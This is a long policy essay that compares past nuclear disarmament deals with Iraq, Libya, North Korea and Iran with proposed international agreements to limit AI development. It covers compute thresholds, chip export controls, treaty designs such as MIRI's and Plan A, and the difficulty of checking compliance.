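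Scholars still disagree about why the Iraq war started. According to *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), one school thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, while the other thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If fear was the main motive, the war fits Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a state attacks a rival that is innocent but cannot prove it, and better records might have prevented the war. If the motive was dominance, the United States might still have invaded even if Saddam had handed over everything in 1991 with a full inventory.

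### Libya: what Gaddafi gave and what he got

Libya had bought most of its nuclear programme from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to several countries. It had a bomb design and had ordered 10,000 centrifuges, but had set up only a few for testing. On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up the whole programme.

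In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment from Libya to Tennessee, and a ship collected most of the rest in March. Russia took back highly enriched reactor fuel, and IAEA inspectors checked what Libya had declared. Libya's breakout time had been several years even before the deal, so Gaddafi gave up only a distant prospect of a bomb. In Bas and Coe's terms this was an early deal, which requires smaller concessions.

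The United States ended most of its trade sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Neither the United States nor Britain promised to keep Gaddafi in power.

Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq with frightening Gaddafi into the deal. Martin Indyk, who had worked on the Middle East under President Clinton, replied that Libya had already offered to give up weapons programmes in 1999, when no invasion was imminent. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) counts Libya among the countries that approached Washington offering to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations. Fear and the hope of better relations probably both mattered, but Gaddafi's decision alone does not show how much each did.

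In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces fired on them. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, Western aircraft attacked his army from March, and rebels killed him in October. The new government then found mustard gas shells that Gaddafi had never declared, so even this model removal was incomplete.

Before the war was over, North Korea and Iran were both presenting Libya's disarmament as a mistake. North Korea's foreign ministry claimed in March 2011 that the West had talked Libya into disarming in order to attack it. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it over. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its government threatened to cancel a summit with Trump.

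Gaddafi might have had no bomb by 2011 even if he had kept his nuclear programme. Western governments intervened because of his army's actions, which the disarmament deal had not covered. But later offers depended on what other leaders believed about Libya. After 2011, a leader asked to disarm could reasonably want a promise about his survival, and an American president cannot easily make such a promise or bind his successors to it.

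### North Korea: a freeze that left the fuel in place

In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. They contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Instead, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October.

North Korea agreed to shut the reactor and the plant that extracts plutonium, and to stop building two larger reactors. It sealed the fuel rods in cans, watched by IAEA inspectors who lived at the site. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, steps towards normal relations, and two modern power reactors with a target date of 2003. An international consortium would build those reactors, whose plutonium is harder to use in weapons. North Korea would dismantle its old plants only when the new ones were complete.

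The freeze hardly changed how long North Korea would need to build its first few bombs. North Korea could have expelled the inspectors at any time and had plutonium within months. But the freeze kept the two unfinished reactors from producing plutonium, which American officials estimated would have been enough for dozens of bombs a year.

In October 2002 an American envoy told North Korean officials that Washington knew they were secretly working on uranium enrichment. The Americans said that the North Koreans had admitted it, which Pyongyang later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and began extracting plutonium from the canned fuel rods. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

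Critics of the Agreed Framework say it failed because North Korea took the oil while pursuing a bomb by another route, uranium enrichment. The Framework had committed North Korea to carrying out an earlier declaration with the South, in which both countries renounced enrichment. The critics also argue that leaving the plants and the fuel on North Korean soil gave Pyongyang leverage it could use whenever it wanted better terms.

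Defenders reply that Washington abandoned an agreement that was working. The plutonium plants stayed shut for eight years. The oil often arrived late, Congress disliked paying for it, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. Bolton, then at the State Department, wrote in his memoirs that the intelligence on uranium was the "hammer" he had been looking for to shatter the agreement. Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote the Belfer Center paper, sides with the defenders and cites the Framework years as evidence that engagement contains such programmes better than isolation does.

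The freeze's defenders explain the first bomb better. North Korea made it with plutonium that became available because the freeze ended, while its uranium programme was probably still years from producing anything useful. Over a longer period, the critics are partly right. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, which a freeze on plutonium alone would not have stopped. Washington could have kept the plutonium frozen while it confronted Pyongyang over uranium, though nobody can know whether North Korea would have accepted this.

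### The Iran deal of 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that let it keep a working enrichment industry. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and agreed to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67%, enough for power stations, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium. American officials expected these steps to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

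The limit on the stockpile mattered as much as the limit on purity, because most of the work of enrichment comes early. If the discarded uranium still contains 0.3% uranium-235, reaching 3.67% takes about 64% of the work needed to reach 90%, and reaching 60% takes about 98%. A large enough stock at 3.67% would therefore have left Iran with only about a third of the enrichment work for a bomb. Making 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, roughly enough for one weapon, would have taken about 665 kilograms at 3.67%. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contained only about 200 kilograms of uranium, so Iran would have had to enrich more natural uranium to make up the difference.

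Inspectors watched the enrichment plants continuously, as well as the uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran could delay their access to a suspected undeclared site for up to 24 days. In exchange, the other governments lifted most nuclear-related sanctions and agreed on a procedure for restoring them if Iran cheated.

Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire, that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and that it had given Tehran money to spend on allied militias. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, and that year it also reduced inspectors' access. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

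Opponents of the deal take this as proof that it removed too little, since Iran had kept its engineers, stored its spare centrifuges and continued to develop better models. Supporters point out that Iran exceeded the deal's limits only after the United States had ended sanctions relief. These claims are compatible. The deal lengthened breakout time as intended, but a single US election was enough to end it, and Iran could undo its concessions within about three years.

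### From the strikes of 2025 to the deadlock of late 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran announced a new underground enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) recounts that inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked Iran before they could. The United States joined the twelve-day war on 22 June and bombed the main nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

In *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, Messmer (2024) used Osirak to warn against such an attack. The Belfer Center's paper gives a reason Iran might react more strongly than Iraq did. A state at an early stage may find it too costly to replace what it has lost, but one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent.

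Iran has not visibly rebuilt so far. In November 2025 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that it was not enriching uranium anywhere because the attackers had hit its plants, according to Radio Svoboda's *Іран заявляє, що не збагачує уран після ударів США й Ізраїлю*. Satellite images, however, showed more building work inside Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). His statement, which covers sixteen months, is the best evidence in favour of the strikes.

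But the strikes also deprived the outside world of most of its knowledge of the programme. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They have not entered the bombed sites since. When the war began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran knows where it is now. Inspectors also do not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant they were about to visit. Libnanews notes that this is a failure of control and does not prove that Iran has diverted anything.

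Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, and Iran declared itself free of the old deal's limits a month later. Talks in Geneva ended without agreement on 26 February 2026. The next day the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed.

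The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and agreed on a memorandum in June. According to AFP's *US Says Iran Agrees To Dilute Uranium Under Peace Deal* (2026), American officials read out a text under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The text also allowed 60 days to negotiate a final accord and included a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait.

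In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar in early November but refused to discuss it until the United States had met seven demands, as The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reports. A week later Trump suggested he did not need a deal. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. He suspected the inspections were meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

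Late in November Trump said that he would "certainly" hit Pickaxe Mountain if he attacked again, but that Washington had seen no real activity there, according to Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي*. The head of Iran's national security council said the country was considering whether to keep its long-standing ban on nuclear weapons if the fighting resumes, according to i24NEWS's *وكالة الطاقة الذرية تدق ناقوس الخطر بشأن منشأة إيرانية لتخصيب اليورانيوم*. On 1 December Qatar was still trying to restart US-Iran talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

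### Zero enrichment or limited enrichment

The United States and Iran have argued throughout about whether Iran may enrich uranium at all. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff told ABC News in May 2025 that "we cannot allow even 1% of an enrichment capability". A year later an American official summed up the demand for Iran's uranium, which Trump calls "nuclear dust", as "No dust, no deal", according to Iran International's *US demands 'no dust, no deal' in Iran talks* (2026). In June another official said that what Iran received would depend on what it did. If the Iranians "dismantle their nuclear program or their nuclear facilities, they'll get something else", he said, according to Japan Today's *Iran deal very close; signing possible in coming days, U.S. official says*.

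In February 2026 Araghchi called a complete halt to enrichment "absolutely unacceptable". He wanted the talks to cover "scenarios in which uranium enrichment continues, alongside assurances" that it was peaceful, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Signals Willingness to Dilute Enriched Uranium in Exchange for Sanctions Relief*. The dispute also affected the April ceasefire. The Persian text of Iran's plan included American "acceptance of enrichment", but the English versions that its diplomats gave to journalists did not, according to Mint's *Did Iran agree to end its nuclear enrichment as part of ceasefire?* (2026). In June Iran's state news agency insisted on "Iran's right to enrich uranium and the retention of enriched material", NDTV reported in *Iran Reiterates Right To Enrich Uranium As Trump Teases Peace Deal*.

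The technical case for banning enrichment entirely is strong. If Iran may not run any centrifuges, then any centrifuge inspectors find running is a violation, and nobody has to argue about how many are allowed or how pure the uranium is. Iran would also have no stock of uranium on which most of the work of enriching to weapons grade was already done. Limits that expire, as those in the 2015 deal would have, at best postpone the problem.

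The case for limited enrichment rests mostly on what Iran will accept. Iran has refused to end enrichment through sanctions, two wars and the death of its leader, so the practical alternative to limits has been a programme that nobody inspects. In a hypothetical example, if a limited programme could break out in 12 months and inspectors would notice after one, the other side would have 11 months to act. If a ban lengthened breakout to 24 months but Iran rejected inspectors along with it, and spies noticed only after 20 months, the other side would have 4 months. A ban that Iran accepted and inspectors could check would be better than either, but Washington has not obtained one by negotiation or bombing.

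Some proposals lie in between, such as an enrichment plant that several countries would own jointly. In February, diplomats in the region thought Iran might discuss this. Since the second war, Iran has set more conditions for any talks, including an end to the American blockade and access to its frozen money, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table*.

### What separates the four cases

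| Case | What the state gave up | Breakout time | What it got in return | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Nearly all weapons and plants | Three or four years in 1990, much longer by 2003 | Sanctions stayed, then invasion | Left in 1998, returned in 2002 |
| Libya, 2003 | Its known nuclear equipment | Several years, then no programme | Trade and diplomatic relations, then Western air strikes in 2011 | Checked the removal |
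| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Use of its plutonium plants | A few months throughout | Oil, often late, and no finished reactor | Stayed until December 2002 |
| Iran, 2015–2018 | Most of its enriched uranium and the use of most centrifuges | From two or three months to about a year | Sanctions relief until 2018 | Stayed, with less access from 2021, until June 2025 |

Removal did best at preventing a bomb. Iraq and Libya lost their equipment and never built one, while North Korea kept its equipment and did. But Saddam and Gaddafi, who disarmed, were overthrown and killed after foreign attacks, while Kim Jong Il, who tested a bomb, died in office and left the country to his son. Khamenei had stopped just short of a weapon when American and Israeli strikes killed him. Any government now asked to disarm can see what happened to these leaders, which makes the next removal harder to achieve.

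American promises to North Korea and Iran lasted about as long as the governments that made them. George W. Bush let Clinton's Agreed Framework with North Korea lapse, and Trump withdrew from Obama's Iran deal. Both agreements spread the American side of the bargain over many years, so the weaker state had to trust future presidents. Libya received most of its reward within three years, and that bargain held. These cases favour agreements in which both sides deliver in small matched steps, so that neither is owed much when a government changes.

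After inspectors left North Korea, it extracted plutonium from its fuel rods. Their absence from Iraq after 1998 also did damage, because it let American analysts believe in a programme that did not exist.

Iraq's nuclear knowledge easily survived the bombing of Osirak because Israel destroyed a reactor but left the scientists alive. In June 2025 Israel also killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists, but Iran has trained thousands of people over several decades. Iraq's knowledge did fade after 1991, when its nuclear scientists spent twelve years on other work in a ruined economy. AI engineers would forget much less if they kept building permitted commercial systems.

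We cannot isolate a cause from four cases that differ in more than four ways, because almost any explanation can be made to fit them. North Korea could shell Seoul and had China's support, which protected it from the kind of attack that Iraq suffered. Libya may have disarmed easily because it had so little to lose, in which case we can infer little from it about a state with working plants. The cases are also not independent. Iran's leaders watched what happened to Gaddafi, and North Korea's leaders had seen what happened to Saddam when they began extracting plutonium again in 2003.

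## What an AI agreement could take away, and how quickly it could be rebuilt

Inspectors could dismantle Iraq's nuclear plants, but the files, methods and skills behind AI would survive the loss of any building. How much a state could lose, and how soon it could recover, therefore varies a lot between the components of AI.

Nobody has good figures for how long rebuilding would take. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list among their open questions how long a country would need to produce its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. Most estimates have to come from ordinary commercial projects, whose builders were not rebuilding after a treaty or an air strike.

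### Chips and data centres

A government could remove compute by destroying chips, shipping them abroad or switching them off. *Article VII* of a draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors would have to keep checking that the chips stay off. A government could accept this more easily than destroying chips. But it would add little to breakout time, because the owner could throw the inspectors out and probably have the chips running again within days.

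Compute is the easiest component to check, partly because only a few companies have much of it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them into the data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They would still miss any chips in data centres they did not know about.

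A country that lost its data centres but could still buy chips would recover quickly, since developers have built a frontier facility in about four months. If nobody would sell it chips, it would have to make its own.

### Chip factories

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Removing the ability to make these chips would mean closing the most advanced factories and dismantling the lithography machines. Inspectors could check that fairly well, because such a factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to conceal.

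Rebuilding chip factories would be slow. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, even with its experience and access to ASML's lithography machines. A country without those machines would need longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

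In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. Removing both would lengthen breakout time more than any other form of removal, but it would be extremely expensive because the same factories make chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Closing only the factories would leave millions of AI chips in use until they wore out.

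### Export controls: denial without an agreement

The United States has been trying to deny China this component without any agreement since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, then sold Chinese customers versions with slower links between chips, until Washington banned those too in October 2023. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

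American policy has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and that summer it allowed them again. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200. The November 2026 rules on chips and rented overseas computing tightened restrictions again.

Smugglers have got around some of the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range shows how little outsiders know about the trade, and the estimate is now rather old. In December 2025 the US Justice Department confirmed that some smuggling operations are large, describing a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least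 $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

Export controls on chips have not stopped Chinese developers from staying close to the frontier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on several tests four months after OpenAI had previewed it. Critics of the controls point to R1, but supporters quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

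Supporters want the controls partly to gain time. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead so that Washington has longer to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They also recommend developing verification technology and preparing for diplomacy, which matters because a lead helps in bargaining only if the leading country is willing to trade some of it away. Critics share Trump's worry that the controls push China to make its own chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the competition has held back an international framework for AI safety.

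Supporters often look at how many chips Chinese companies have, while critics look at how good the resulting models are. These measures can diverge because ideas cross borders more easily than hardware. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress piggybacks on American progress, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, though Gan derives this figure from assumptions, not measurements.

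If most Chinese progress does come from shared ideas, chip controls can work as intended and still leave a gap of only about seven months between the best models. Nobody can observe what the gap would have been without the controls. The evidence suggests that they limit how much AI China can train and run, but not that they remove the capability.

### Model weights and algorithms

Inspectors could never be sure that a state had deleted every copy of a model's weights, since even the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-R1 fit on a portable hard drive. Checking whether a state had deleted R1 would already be pointless, because DeepSeek published the weights and people all over the world have downloaded them.

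A state that actually deleted its private models but kept its chips and training code could train replacements within months. Guarding the weights would therefore make more sense than deleting them. One option is to keep them in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

Governments cannot remove published algorithms. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can be read in an afternoon. Governments could forbid further research or keep new results secret, but a state that broke a research ban would start from everything already known and would not have to rebuild anything.

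### Skills and whether a technology can be "uninvented"

The remaining component is people, whose knowledge may be easier to lose than it looks. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with American bomb designers to argue that written information is not enough to design a bomb. Designers also need tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement they acquire by working with experienced colleagues and seeing what happens in tests.

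The spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed until 1949 to test their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent a good deal, though it would know they could be built.

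An American experiment in the 1960s suggests a limit to this. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. In under three years they produced a design that experts judged workable. But they did not have to make the fissile material or build the device, which require much of the practical skill.

AI developers also rely on skill that isn't in their published papers. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A team has to find the faulty part, restart the run and notice when the model has stopped learning properly. A country with the chips and the code but no experienced team would probably waste a lot of computing time at first.

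AI skills are harder to lose than bomb-making skills, for two reasons. An AI engineer can try an idea on a small model and see the result the same day, whereas bomb designers could rarely test a full weapon. Engineers also put much of what they learn into software that monitors the chips and restarts failed jobs, and this software can be copied exactly. DeepSeek's quick success with R1 suggests that a capable team can work out a rival's unpublished method in months.

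AI systems may eventually have the skills needed to develop AI themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that once a system can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. A bomb designer takes his judgement with him when he retires, but a saved file containing an expert AI engineer would work just as well twenty years later. If nobody keeps such a file, a long halt could erode the skill of running enormous training jobs, though regaining it would take months, or at most a few years.

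### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal for taking away as much as these limits allow. They think artificial superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction, so they want to prevent anyone from building it until developers can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so the United States could not achieve much alone.

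The agreement would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that developers could not legally retrain some models whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

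To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, 16 of them could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need five years for one of 10²⁴. Someone who obeyed the chip limit could therefore carry out small runs, but cheating on large ones would be very slow.

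The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the inspections, but it would allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest secret research.

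Members would restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. If a state or group worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems (how to make AI pursue the goals people intend). Experts would also have to agree that the methods would work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a project that the whole world could monitor. Scher and colleagues think this may take decades.

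The agreement is strict but falls well short of full disarmament. Companies would keep running their existing models, and most of the chips would stay where inspectors could monitor them. At the same assumed speed, a country that seized a monitored site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and reach 10²⁶ in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place makes breakout quick, but they accept this to preserve the benefits of current AI and rely on inspection and a firm response. Among the nuclear cases, this is closer to Iran's limited enrichment than to Libya's empty buildings, although the limit on capability is meant to be much stricter.

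### How a fixed compute limit loosens

The research ban exists because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would each year allow capabilities that needed three times as much compute the year before.

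| Years after the limit starts | What a 10²⁴ run is worth, in FLOP at the starting efficiency | Limit needed to hold capability steady | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10²⁴ run from the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 days |

If efficiency triples every year, it improves a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A training run of 10²² FLOP, which requires no permission, would then produce a system as capable as one trained at the banned level at the start of that period. Within Ho and colleagues' uncertainty range, this could take anywhere from just under three years to almost eight.

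There are reasons to expect slower progress under a limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), find that many past gains were much larger at large scale and that small models have improved far more slowly. Researchers who cannot run big experiments would also discover less. But progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a treaty organisation would have had little warning of it.

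### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* takes a different approach. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a story about the future. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* recounts a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and stop developing new models for a time, while people keep using the existing ones. Development resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling that both governments raise together. They pause again in 2035, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment before restarting development in 2040.

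The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how its agreement would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, declare their existing chips and move nearly all of those to sites that the other side's inspectors can audit. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to need another year or two of work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years.

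The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% is still a large amount of computing power. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate for a secret project equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone finds it. At the speed assumed earlier, that many H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in two days.

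Scher and colleagues would find this alarming, because they think the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. The share matters more in Plan A. The legal projects keep adding compute, which a secret project cannot easily do, so the secret project falls further behind. Alexander reports a calculation that it would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage. This is a reasonable defence as long as the legal systems are safe and their owners can use them against a cheat. If the legal projects stopped advancing for decades, a secret one would have time to overtake them.

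The two plans also treat algorithms in opposite ways. MIRI's agreement would ban dangerous research, while the AI Futures Project's plan would make companies publish all AI research, so that everyone could see what the others were doing and would gain little by keeping a discovery secret. The AI Futures Project's plan would also steer developers towards adding compute instead of improving algorithms, because a hidden project can copy a published method but not a data centre. Ajeya Cotra, in *Total research transparency would be nice*, sees benefits in openness but objects that it would destroy extremely valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China.

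That helps to explain why China might sign. Alexander notes that China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Other countries would receive data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. The United States would give up its lead in return for more safety and a share in an enormous economic boom that might have come anyway. An American government that did not fear losing control of AI would probably reject the deal.

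Plan A has other gaps. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining how each side would see and be able to destroy the other's compute, but not how they would make decisions together. Semafor says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" because of the cooperation it needs from world leaders.

### How deep the limits have to go

The case for restricting research as well as compute rests on how quickly a compute limit loosens. If governments responded only by lowering the limit each year, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and are sure it is undesirable. Restricting a few thousand researchers now could spare everyone else much more intrusive surveillance later. They also worry about entirely new methods that need so much less compute that counting chips would be useless.

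The obvious objection is that no government would sign. The leading state would have to give up its advantage, let rivals question its scientists and accept that it could never be sure what research others were doing with a laptop and a small cluster. If inspectors cannot check a ban well, each side has reason to suspect the other, and a suspicious government will want to keep its own secret programme. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and adding restrictions as political will grows.

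Much depends on how long the agreement must last. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP starts far below the frontier. By the estimate above, after five years of unrestricted research it would allow the equivalent of a 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run using the methods available at the start. Developers' largest runs had probably reached that scale by 2025, so compute limits alone might hold legal training to roughly present capabilities for about five years, provided no new method broke the trend. A treaty limited to compute would be far easier to negotiate, and it might be enough for governments that mainly want time to prepare.

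It would not be enough for Scher and colleagues, who think alignment may take decades. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by contrast, warns that a very long pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and restart the race, perhaps in a worse political climate. Governments that expect a short pause have little reason to accept the political damage of banning research, but those that expect to need decades would have to accept it and persuade their rivals that the danger is great enough to justify it.

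## Checking compliance when capability lies in software and knowledge

A government that agrees to limit AI will want to know whether its rival is complying. How much it needs to know depends on the kind of agreement.

After a removal agreement, inspectors have to show that the rival has hidden nothing, which searching can never fully prove. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival has a secret data centre, and inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding it each year. After three years without a find, the government should still put the chance at about 3%. An incentive-based settlement can work despite that doubt, because the rival only has to expect that inspectors would probably catch it while the other side could still respond. A 50% chance of detection each year may well be enough for that.

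A hidden stock of chips also matters more after states give up their declared chips. If two states keep a million chips each, 20,000 secret ones add 2% to one side's total, but if both have given up all their declared chips, the state that hid 20,000 is the only one with any.

A breach is easier to recognise when an agreement removes a capability, as a ban on all enrichment would in Iran. If an agreement permits commercial AI, inspectors have to work out what each cluster of chips is doing. Under either kind of agreement, the evidence has to arrive while there is still time to respond. A site with 100,000 H100 chips could finish a very large training run in about a month, so inspections twice a year would probably be too late.

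### Why inspection can reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep arming, even when a limit would save both sides money, because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is not enough alone, because a state that wants to prove its innocence can let the other side inspect.

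Their model starts from the same bargain as Bas and Coe's, in which A rewards B for not arming and may go to war if B arms. Here A may also respond with a build-up of its own. Unlike in Bas and Coe's model, B chooses how much A can see. B can remain closed, which leaves A with its own spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. Inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also improve A's prospects in a war.

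The deal therefore requires B to be transparent enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, yet remain secure enough that A would rather keep the deal than exploit what its inspectors have learned. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

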